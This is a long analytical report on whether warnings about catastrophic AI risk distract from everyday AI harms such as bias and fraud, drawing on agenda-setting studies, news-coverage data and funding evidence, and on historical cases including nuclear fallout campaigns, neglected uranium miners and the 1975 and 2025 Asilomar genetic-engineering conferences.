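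To test the model, Zhu used 48 weeks of news and polls from June 1990 to April 1991 on the federal deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. Coverage of the deficit and coverage of the war each drew concern away from the other about equally. But coverage of either increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy. News about the recession had no statistically reliable effect on concern about the other two.

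Zhu nevertheless called competition the norm, because four of the six relationships pointed in that direction. Two of those four were not statistically significant, so only one pair of issues clearly competed. The data also favoured the theory. The polls asked for the most important problem facing the country, and Zhu had to fill the gaps between 16 polls to get weekly figures. But longer records seem to support the theory. CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a summary from the research centre that Zhu directs, reports that competition prevailed over cooperation in about 60 years of American data.

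Concerns about extinction and biased software might compete for attention, as the war and the deficit did, or one might draw attention to the other, as the war did to the recession. Much probably depends on whether reporters connect them. An article about rogue AI agents that also covers who is liable when a hiring program discriminates would draw readers' attention to the everyday harm, but a profile of a researcher who expects everyone to die probably would not.

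Counts of news stories don't suggest that extinction has taken over. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a language model sorted 16,312 English-language articles about the negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories:

- societal risks, such as job losses and political deception: 50.6 per cent
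- legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy: 32.9 per cent
- cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI: 14.2 per cent
- unsafe content, such as fake sexual images: 8.3 per cent
- existential risks: 7.2 per cent
- environmental risks: 1.9 per cent

Mentions of existential risk were most common in right-leaning outlets, at 9.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets mentioned environmental damage in only 0.7 per cent of their articles.

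These percentages are rough because the model's labels often differed from those of human readers and the sample left out articles behind paywalls. Each article also counted equally, so a front-page story about extinction had no more weight than a short item about copyright. If a few prominent stories shape what politicians talk about, the 7 per cent figure could understate the influence of existential risk.

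A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a model to classify 12,385 articles from six countries, and the model agreed with human readers much better than in the first study. In the United States, 37 per cent of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, and 20 per cent covered unsafe or faulty AI systems. The second category includes both ordinary unreliability and threats to humanity. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about ordinary unreliability, such as chatbots whose safeguards break easily, and right-leaning outlets about threats to humanity.

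The study also shows that a category may reveal little about whose harm gets attention. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 25 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets' articles included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning outlets' articles described mortgage software that turned down people of colour.

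Both samples end in October 2024, so they predate the extinction warnings of September 2026. They also combine nearly three years of coverage, which hides any week-to-week competition between topics. To detect displacement, researchers would need to check whether stories about bias or fraud became rarer in weeks when stories about extinction became more common. They would also have to account for the total amount of AI news, since the release of a new chatbot can increase both kinds of story.

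### Signs of displacement in policy and funding

Swoboda and colleagues rely largely on Grunewald for evidence about resources. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, examined five kinds of evidence in late 2023. He considered each of them weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction hypothesis.

The first was policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, although extinction had been in the news for months. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit, which opened two days later, three of the four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald replied that international meetings naturally discuss global dangers, just as climate summits leave litter to local governments. That is a fair defence of the organisers, but it also describes how everyday harms can disappear from an agenda without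 anyone deciding that they matter less. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) complains of such a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the hypothetical ones discussed in influential international initiatives.

Grunewald also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk from AI affected interest in 14 related topics, controlling for interest in AI generally. For ten topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When searches for existential risk rose, so did searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. The effects were small, and four results out of 14 don't establish a pattern, but they would be consistent with a dispute that made some critics better known without interesting people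 in the harms they study.

The third kind of evidence, growth in Twitter followers, is ambiguous in the same way. Several critics, including Bender and Narayanan, gained followers faster during the warnings of catastrophe in spring 2023. The new followers may have learned about discrimination, or they may have followed them for the argument about doomsday.

Grants are a more direct measure. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. But foundations often take months to decide on grants, so this one may reflect priorities from before the warnings.

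Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, where campaigners seldom accuse one another of distraction. The comparison proved little, because it is hard to tell whether governments would have done more about air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, if climate change had received less attention. Rich countries had mostly controlled their air pollution before they took up climate change.

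The main weakness of this evidence is that growth in work on everyday harms doesn't rule out displacement. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, including $8 million for work on everyday harms. After a wave of warnings about catastrophe, it doubles its budget to $20 million and gives that work $10 million. The work's share of the budget has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, but its funding has risen by $2 million. If the foundation increased its budget only because of the warnings, they added that $2 million. If it would have doubled the budget anyway because of ChatGPT, and kept the old proportions, work on everyday harms would have received $16 million, so the warnings reduced its funding by $6 million.

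### Why stable worry doesn't settle what institutions do

Narayanan separates distraction in people's opinions from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for laws, and thinks the evidence has supported neither. In Narayanan's view, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to work together. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, is more cautious. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

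The caution is sensible, because issues probably compete more fiercely as they move from the public to an institution. Zhu describes agenda-setting as a filter that lets fewer issues through at each stage. Campaign groups can raise thousands of issues, but a legislative committee may have time for only one hearing on AI in a given month, and an agency can spend each dollar only once. The committee could therefore hear only about extinction even if voters care equally about extinction and fraud.

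People's support for action can also fall when their worry doesn't. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less after the researchers mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression. And if executives steer legislators in private, as proponents of the distraction argument suppose, public opinion may not matter.

An experiment on legislators' staff would be more informative than another survey of the public. Researchers could randomly assign offices to receive a briefing on catastrophic AI risks, on everyday harms, on both or on an unrelated subject. Over the next year, the researchers would record the questions each legislator asked at hearings, the bills each legislator sponsored and the hours staff spent on each kind of harm. If offices briefed on catastrophe did less about everyday harms than those briefed on an unrelated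 subject, that would be good evidence of distraction. The experiment would need many offices, since most legislators sponsor few AI bills in a year.

It is hard to randomly assign warnings to large foundations, but researchers could classify every AI grant from several years before and after a burst of publicity, such as the resignations of September 2026. They could then compare foundations whose staff followed the debate closely with similar ones that paid it little attention. They would need to record amounts as well as shares, and include grants outside AI, because money for AI safety might be taken from grants for malaria or the arts rather than from work on bias.

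Even a clear finding that money had moved would not settle whether moving it was a mistake. A foundation that shifted its budget after the Hugging Face break-in might have overreacted to the headlines, or it might have learned that the danger was greater than it had thought. Calling the shift a distraction assumes that the money would have done more good where it was, which depends on the probabilities the forecasters disagree about.

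## Nuclear war, fallout and uranium mining

Critics of nuclear weapons have been choosing between catastrophic and everyday harms since 1945. They focused mainly on nuclear war in the 1940s, fallout in the 1950s and missile defence in the late 1960s. Throughout those years, uranium miners breathed radioactive gas at work, and few people outside the industry noticed.

### The atomic scientists' movement

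Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists who had helped build the bomb founded a lobbying group, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They warned that other countries would soon have the bomb and that no defence could stop it. They helped persuade Congress to put atomic research under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). They also campaigned for international control of atomic energy, but the American proposal for it, the Baruch Plan, failed at the United Nations.

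The scientists said much less about people the weapons programme exposed to radiation in peacetime. An early version of the plan, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write, would have put the world's uranium mines under an international authority. The aim was to stop governments from diverting ore to secret bombs, not to protect miners.

In July 1946 the US military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, after moving the residents away. Some atomic scientists had warned that the tests would make the water dangerously radioactive, and that radiation could kill a ship's crew even if the ship stayed afloat. The military ended the test series early because of the radiation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, and the people of Bikini still cannot return.

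Their emphasis on war probably did little harm to other victims at first. Tests in Nevada began only in 1951, and the American uranium boom had hardly started, so the movement could not have drawn attention away from people harmed later. But some people were already at risk, including plutonium workers in the United States and miners in the Belgian Congo, where the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from, as the historian Gabrielle Hecht (2012) notes in *An elemental force*.

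### Fallout and the baby tooth survey

Nuclear explosions throw up radioactive debris, which drifts on the wind and comes down as *fallout*. Official research on fallout began with the question of how many bombs countries could explode before they endangered humanity. According to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021), researchers at Los Alamos suspected in 1945 that 10,000 megatons might be enough. (A megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT, and all atmospheric tests to date add up to about 440 megatons.) The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) later secretly collected more than 1,500 samples of human tissue to study how fallout accumulates in the body. Many came from dead children whose parents had not consented.

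On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini. Its yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. In November an Atomic Energy Commission official told the agency's advisers that everyone in the United States had probably received a dose to the thyroid from that spring's tests. That estimate was private, but the fishermen's illness had already made fallout a public issue.

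In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling drafted a petition with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. More than 9,000 scientists had signed it by the time Pauling presented it to the United Nations in January 1958. The three scientists used both an everyday harm and a catastrophic one to argue for a test ban. They wrote that every test harmed people's health and would increase the number of children born with serious defects, and that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and could be a first step towards disarmament.

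The St Louis baby tooth survey, which began in December 1958, gave campaigners measurements of strontium-90 in children's teeth. Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that behaves like calcium. Rain carries it onto pasture, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk absorb it into their bones and teeth. About half of the strontium-90 in people's diet came from milk, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information, the group of scientists and residents who ran the project.

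Parents donated about 320,000 milk teeth, and each child got a button with the words "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Volunteers sorted the teeth by type, place and date of birth, and whether the child had been bottle-fed. A laboratory at Washington University then ground up each batch and measured its strontium-90. In late 1961 Louise Reiss, the doctor who directed the survey, reported the first results in *Science*. Front teeth from bottle-fed children born in late 1954 contained 0.588 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, three times the 0.188 in those born in late 1951. A later analysis found a 20- to 80-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963.

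The survey measured exposure rather than illness, and estimates of the illness still vary enormously. Alvarez and Mangano cite a government estimate that worldwide fallout caused 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans. That estimate left out radioactive material that people breathed in or swallowed. They also cite an economist's estimate that the Nevada tests alone caused 395,000 to 695,000 American deaths.

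### What the test ban changed

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground.

Writers disagree about how much the tooth survey contributed to the test ban treaty. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits it with persuading President Kennedy to sign. Alvarez and Mangano more cautiously say it played an important role in ratification. Louise Reiss's husband Eric, also a doctor, told the Senate in August 1963 about fallout building up in people, and Commoner recalled that well-informed letters from parents had won over senators. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey also contributed to President Eisenhower's earlier pause in testing, but this is unlikely, because the pause began in November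 1958, a month before the survey did. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments and sped up the talks.

The treaty cut fallout without ending tests. The three countries had carried out 591 tests by the end of 1963 and carried out 1,199 more afterwards, according to yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. About 455 of the earlier tests were above ground or under water, but all the later ones were underground. France and China did not sign and conducted another 69 atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980.

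*Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), estimates the average person's yearly dose from fallout. The dose from breathing in strontium-90 is a good guide to how much fallout was coming down at the time.

| Year | Dose from inhaled strontium-90 (microsieverts) | Dose from all fallout (microsieverts) |
|---|---|---|
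| 1959 | 0.75 | 37 |
| 1960 | 0.20 | 19 |
| 1963 | 1.87 | 113 |
| 1967 | 0.13 | 25 |

Inhaled strontium-90 fell by 93 per cent in the four years after the treaty. It had also fallen during the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961 and risen again after the Soviet Union and the United States resumed, which supports the link between testing and the inhaled dose. Levels in the body fell more slowly because strontium-90 stays in soil and bone for decades. The average level in the jawbones of stillborn babies in St Louis fell by about half within five years of the treaty, according to CounterPunch's *Baby Tooth Science* (2010).

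The arms race continued. The world had roughly 33,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and 70,000 in 1986.

### Whether fallout displaced nuclear war

Concern about fallout did not obviously reduce concern about war while the campaign lasted. The historian Paul Boyer cites a 1959 poll, taken when fallout was a leading public issue, in which 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem. By 1964 only 16 per cent did, but that drop came after the treaty had dealt with fallout.

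The treaty may have contributed to the fall. Parents who had joined the movement to protect their children's milk had less reason to stay in it, and underground tests gave newspapers little to photograph. But the Cuban crisis had also ended peacefully, a hotline now connected Washington and Moscow, and civil rights and the Vietnam War were taking up more of the news.

A campaign focused only on war would probably not have won a stronger treaty, because it would have faced the same obstacles. The negotiators had tried to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. Kennedy also promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win the military's support. But the fallout campaign made it easier for governments to satisfy the public with a treaty that did not limit the weapons themselves.

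It also gave the most attention to people who were not the worst affected. According to UNSCEAR, the average person worldwide received about 1 millisievert from fallout between 1945 and 1999, less than half of what natural sources deliver in one year. The 180,000 people living near the Nevada site received 2.8 millisieverts on average from external radiation alone, and a few received 60 to 90. On the islands that Castle Bravo contaminated, the highest dose was 1,900 millisieverts. Campaigners had a good reason to talk about ordinary children in St Louis, because senators' constituents, few of whom lived in the Marshall Islands, could imagine their own children in the same position.

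### The campaign against missile defence

In September 1967 the US government announced a system of *anti-ballistic missiles*, which would shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Many scientists thought the system would make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 50. The other can restore its threat by building 50 more, so both spend more money and neither is safer. In a crisis, the defended country might also be tempted to strike first, hoping to destroy most of its rival's missiles and intercept the rest.

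Stix and Maas attribute the campaign's influence to the scientists' strong agreement on concrete policy goals and to their contacts among American officials and Soviet scientists. They contrast the campaign with the failed attempt at international control in 1946. The scientists now asked governments not to build one kind of defence, rather than to give up nuclear weapons. People could support this request whether they wanted disarmament or a stable balance of terror.

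People in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having interceptors with nuclear warheads near their homes. This everyday concern helped the scientists who opposed the missile defense plan because of the arms race. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the planned sites to remote missile bases, which answered the residents' complaint but not the scientists'. The scientists kept campaigning, and the plan survived in the Senate that August by a single vote. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each to two defended sites.

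The scientists can take only part of the credit for the treaty. The system's high cost and doubts about whether it would work also helped make the treaty possible. The scientists' narrow aim also had a drawback. A companion agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on adding warheads.

The campaign did nothing for people already harmed by nuclear tests or uranium mines. But it doesn't seem to have drawn attention away from them, since the United States set its first national limit on radon in uranium mines in 1967, the same year the dispute over missile defence became prominent.

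### Why uranium mines did not count as nuclear

Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas. Radon decays into particles that lodge in the lungs and can cause cancer decades later. Specialists had known since the early twentieth century that Czech miners of radioactive ore had high rates of lung cancer.

The US Atomic Energy Commission offered rewards for uranium finds from the late 1940s and was the only legal buyer. Prospectors and small companies dug hundreds of mines on the Colorado Plateau, many of them on Navajo land. *Africa and the Nuclear World* (Hecht 2009) recounts that when the agency's own scientists raised concerns about radiation, it refused to regulate the mines, arguing that they came under ordinary state and federal mining rules, not the special rules for atomic energy. This left radon to state officials and the US Public Health Service, who lacked the expertise or authority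 to enforce limits.

Public Health Service researchers needed the mine owners' permission to enter the mines, and had to agree not to tell miners why they were taking measurements. Miners' families were exposed too. *What The Mines Left Behind* (Wild, 2026) describes children in Sawmill, Arizona, on the Navajo reservation, who ran to hug their father when he came home from work in clothes covered with yellow dust.

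Hecht argues that whether something counts as "nuclear" depends on politics as well as radioactivity. Supporters and opponents of the bomb both described it as unlike anything else people had made, because it could destroy the world. Governments created special agencies, instruments and safety rules for bombs and reactors, but officials could treat a uranium mine like any other mine, even though its workers received more internal radiation than anyone else in the industry.

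The label could also change when it suited a government. In 1957, South Africa wanted a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it had uranium mines and no nuclear facilities. *Nuclear impacts* (Macfarlane, 2012), a commentary on Hecht's work, reports that South Africa successfully argued that the mines made it a nuclear country. Decades later, South Africa's mining companies used much the same argument as the AEC to keep their mines under ordinary rules.

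France treated its own uranium mines as nuclear sites from the start. Its atomic energy agency monitored them with the same equipment it used at reactors, and by 1962 it had collected 35,000 radon samples, compared with the US Public Health Service's 6,000. The radon measurements were essential because the miners' personal radiation detectors recorded gamma rays from the rock but not radiation from particles in the lungs. The agency announced in 1958 that no miner had been overexposed, but retired miners described early shafts with little ventilation and places where the meter's needle went off the scale.

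Miners in Africa received even less notice. Hecht writes that African countries supplied 20 to 50 per cent of the Western world's uranium in any given year of the Cold War. A 1995 US government report on nuclear proliferation did not list Gabon, Niger or Namibia as having any nuclear activities, although they produced over a quarter of the world's uranium that year. Illnesses from four decades of uranium production in Gabon remain largely invisible.

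### Compensation since 1990

American miners and their families sued the federal government and lost. In a case brought by Navajo miners, the courts held that the decision not to warn them was a policy choice, for which the government could not be sued. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered $100,000 to miners with certain lung diseases in recognition of their contribution to national security. It also offered smaller sums to people exposed to fallout from American tests. Hecht argues that the status of American uranium mining as nuclear work was contested until the act passed.

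The law left out anyone who started mining uranium after 1971, by which time the government had stopped buying ore for weapons, though the later miners breathed the same radon. Congress added mill workers and ore haulers in 2000, but let the law lapse in June 2024.

Congress revived and expanded the radiation compensation programme in July 2025 as part of a large budget law. According to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, it now covers people who worked in uranium mines or mills, hauled ore, drilled for samples or helped to clean up sites in eleven states between 1942 and 1990. They generally need to have worked for at least a year and developed one of the listed lung or kidney diseases, but don't have to prove that radiation caused it. Miners still receive $100,000, the same as in 1990, although prices are now about two and a half times as high.

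Between the revival of the US radiation compensation program and 17 November 2026, people filed more than 67,000 claims and the Justice Department approved more than 14,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026). WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026) reported that nearly 50,000 claims were awaiting a decision in October. These totals also include claims from people exposed to fallout and to waste from making the first bombs, so they don't show how many miners have been paid.

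The deadline for claims is 31 December 2027. Stone (2025) objects that temporary extensions leave survivors and their families repeatedly uncertain whether Congress will renew the programme. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that James Moylan, Guam's delegate to Congress, introduced a bill in August 2026 to expand the law again. Even the expanded law covers only mines in the United States, so it excludes the Congolese miners who dug uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

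### Whether distraction explains the neglect of miners

The French government monitored its uranium mines in the 1950s, even while it was building its own bomb. If fear of nuclear war had crowded out concern for miners, they should have fared badly wherever that fear was strong. The French case suggests that it mattered more which agency was responsible for the miners than how much people worried about war. This is only one comparison, though, and the French agency overstated its own success.

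Secrecy explains why many miners did not know about the danger, but it does not explain why outsiders ignored it. Duncan Holaday, who led the Public Health Service's study, described the miners' exposure to specialists from 24 countries at an open conference in Vienna in 1963, so anyone who wanted to campaign for the miners could have used his results.

Racism made matters worse. Navajo miners often earned less than white miners and went back into the tunnels soon after blasting, while the air was still full of dust. Many spoke little English, and the Navajo language had no word for radiation. In South Africa, white foremen sent Black workers to the places with the least ventilation and the most radon. But racism can't be the whole explanation, because most of the roughly 4,100 American miners in the Public Health Service's study were white, and the researchers did not warn them either.

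Weak labour protection fits more of the evidence. American uranium miners worked for many small companies, and no regulator had clear power to close a dangerous mine. In France, miners' unions were demanding better protection by the early 1960s. The AEC also had a strong reason not to intervene in the mines, since it was buying the ore and stricter rules could have raised the price or slowed production.

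Fear of a Soviet attack was one reason the government wanted so much uranium. The risk of nuclear war therefore did harm the miners, but by raising demand for weapons rather than by drawing public attention away from mining. Officials preparing for war did far more to cause the neglect of miners than scientists trying to prevent war.

Miners also gained little from the campaign against fallout, although it concerned an everyday harm from the same nuclear industry. The Public Health Service helped to pay for the laboratory work on baby teeth, and the organisers publicised the results widely, but the same agency had agreed to keep quiet about the danger in the mines. This was partly because more people might complain about fallout, which reached every voter's children, than about the mines, where the workers were a few thousand men in remote places.

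Someone counting expected deaths could defend putting fallout first, though giving priority to the worst off would have meant starting with the miners. A miner can qualify for compensation by showing 40 "working level months" of radon exposure, which by a common conversion is at least 200 millisieverts. The average person had received only about 1 millisievert from fallout by 1999, but fallout reached about 3 billion people. If a millisievert adds 1 in 20,000 to the risk of fatal cancer, as radiation regulators usually assume, the fallout dose would eventually kill about 150,000 of them, far more people than worked in American uranium mines.

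Public attention helped the miners once they got it. In March 1967 the *Washington Post* reported on their deaths, and two months later the labor secretary, Willard Wirtz, announced the first national limit on radon in the mines, though it took several more years to become enforceable. The atomic scientists or the fallout campaigners could probably have brought about a limit sooner if they had taken up the miners' case in the 1950s, and they would not have had to stop campaigning against the bomb.

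## How genetic engineers and nanotechnologists settled which risks to address

Unlike the atomic scientists, who never formally decided to leave uranium miners out of their campaign, genetic engineers did formally decide to leave some risks out. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to agree on ways to stop altered microbes escaping from laboratories. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and hardly anyone mentioned commercial use. Nanotechnologists, who work with structures a few billionths of a metre across, narrowed their list of risks between 2000 and 2004 without any such meeting.

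### From a tumour virus to Asilomar

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus, SV40, into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, and urged him to stop. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg put off the experiment.

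Biologists were already debating the wider uses of genetic engineering. That same summer, about eighty scientists at a school in Sicily where Berg lectured discussed its hazards and prospects until midnight. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the organisers had set the evening aside for discussing the technology's political and social implications.

By 1973 a new enzyme had made it easy to join DNA from unrelated species. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside cells. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone complied.

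The pause was to last until an international conference could assess the danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the conference was meant to review scientific progress and deal with "potential biohazards". Berg chose the guests, about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists.

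Many of the guests at Asilomar were worried about biological warfare. The organisers ruled the subject out because they expected it to cause alarm, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). They also said that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already dealt with it. But the convention did not take effect until a month after the conference and provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union had signed it but was secretly expanding its weapons programme. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme.

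Berg also knew, unlike most of the guests, that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method of genetic engineering in November 1974. He had found out a few weeks before the meeting and was horrified. Cobb thinks that if the news had got out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. The patent eventually earned Stanford and its partner, the University of California, about $255 million.

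### The containment rules

The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels:

| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
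| Low | Putting DNA from a frog or fish into bacteria | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, safety cabinets, laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened microbes |
| High | Making a very dangerous bacterium resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

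Genetic engineers agreed not to do some experiments at all for the time being. These included copying DNA from the most dangerous microbes, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

The most original part of the rules was the biological barrier, a microbe so weakened that it could hardly live outside the laboratory. Suppose a litre of culture holds a trillion bacteria, one in a million gets past the physical barriers, and one in 100 million of those survives outside. On average, 0.01 bacteria per litre would escape and survive, compared with up to a million if the bacteria were not weakened. A 1,000-litre factory tank, however, would release an average of ten survivors. This is one reason the scientists treated large cultures as riskier. They also warned that use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems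 later, but they left those problems for others to deal with.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the rules provisionally the day after the conference and later made compliance a condition of funding.

### Whether the narrow question was a good choice

The best defence of the organisers is that the meeting reached an agreement. Cobb points out that it had one limited aim, which a vote could achieve. Even so, it nearly failed. On the last morning people argued over grammar, levels of danger and whether they could vote on each paragraph. One scientist shouted that the committee had "prostituted" his group's report. When Berg called for a show of hands, only four or five people voted against, among them James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a pause. A debate about weapons or human heredity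 would almost certainly have ended without an agreement.

The rules also changed how people worked. Before the 1970s, laboratory workers often handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Berg later counted better laboratory safety among the conference's most important results. Scientists broke the rules at least once. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, mentions that during the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet approved.

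The historian Charles Weiner objected that the Asilomar conference had dealt with the safety of the tools, "the means, not the ends". Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, quote this with approval. They also quote David Baltimore, one of the organisers, who told an audience in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they might be liable for injuries and that the secretary of labor might set their rules. Fredrickson thinks the warnings strengthened their resolve to finish the job themselves.

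In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright studies genetic engineering policy in the United States and Britain from 1972 to 1982 as a contest between interest groups for control of the technology. On this view, how the problem was defined helped decide who would be in charge. Molecular biologists were the obvious experts if the danger was an escaped microbe, but only one group among many if it was the alteration of human beings or the ownership of genes.

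The genetic engineers were not the best experts on escaped microbes. When an epidemiologist asked how many members of one working group had handled organisms that cause epidemics, the members sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Two British bacteriologists presented evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* seldom passes its genes to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved on too fast for most people to absorb it. Specialists did not dismiss the danger of turning that strain into an epidemic germ until 1977, and the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978.

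The Asilomar conference could have kept its question narrow and still invited a wider range of people. Science for the People circulated a letter there asking for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. The following year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, none of them genetic engineers, to look into them. After months of hearings, the panel let the work go ahead with slightly stricter rules than the NIH required.

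The excluded subjects soon returned to public debate. Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes Berg clenching his jaw on public television as the biologist Ethan Signer warned that the technique could lead to the "genetic engineering of people". Berg told a senator that the exercise in public policy had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

Of the choices made at Asilomar, leaving out weapons looks the worst today. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, while nobody is known to have died from any of the hazards debated at Asilomar. But the anthrax was a natural strain, so rules on genetic engineering would not have covered it. Baltimore has said that natural organisms still make more promising weapons than artificial ones, although Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant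 to antibiotics. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have exposed a secret programme when some of its own scientists were in the room, but it might have led biologists to campaign for inspections.

### The 2025 anniversary and mirror life

About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary, and this time the organisers tried to leave out much less. They set five themes: dangerous microbes and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the public's role. The participants included critics of the industry and members of Indigenous communities, and a fifth were young researchers.

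The wider agenda produced weaker agreement. In 1975 almost everyone had backed a single text. This time participants wrote short appeals, which they called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least 10 per cent of participants endorsed. Cobb, who attended, found the appeals on specific dangers more detailed than those on ownership and community control. Two appeals on using genetic engineering in conservation only set out the arguments on each side.

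Still, nobody debated the genetic alteration of human embryos, which was not on the agenda. There was little discussion of *gain-of-function* research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although the organisers had specifically raised the subject. Cobb says these discussions followed their own logic and that the organisers did not want the gaps.

Mirror life got much more attention. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left- and right-handed, and life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise molecules by their shape. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists,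 some of whom had worked towards building mirror cells, thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and asked that nobody try.

Critics have attacked the handling of this warning for two reasons. Stevens and Newman, writing just before the anniversary meeting, complained that its organisers had thought more about how the research might continue than about whether it should stop. They also reported that some critics wondered why a technology nobody can yet build was getting such urgent attention when gain-of-function research was getting so little. Those critics believe gain-of-function research may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, a belief Cobb calls mistaken. Their objection is a version of the distraction hypothesis in which both risks are catastrophic.

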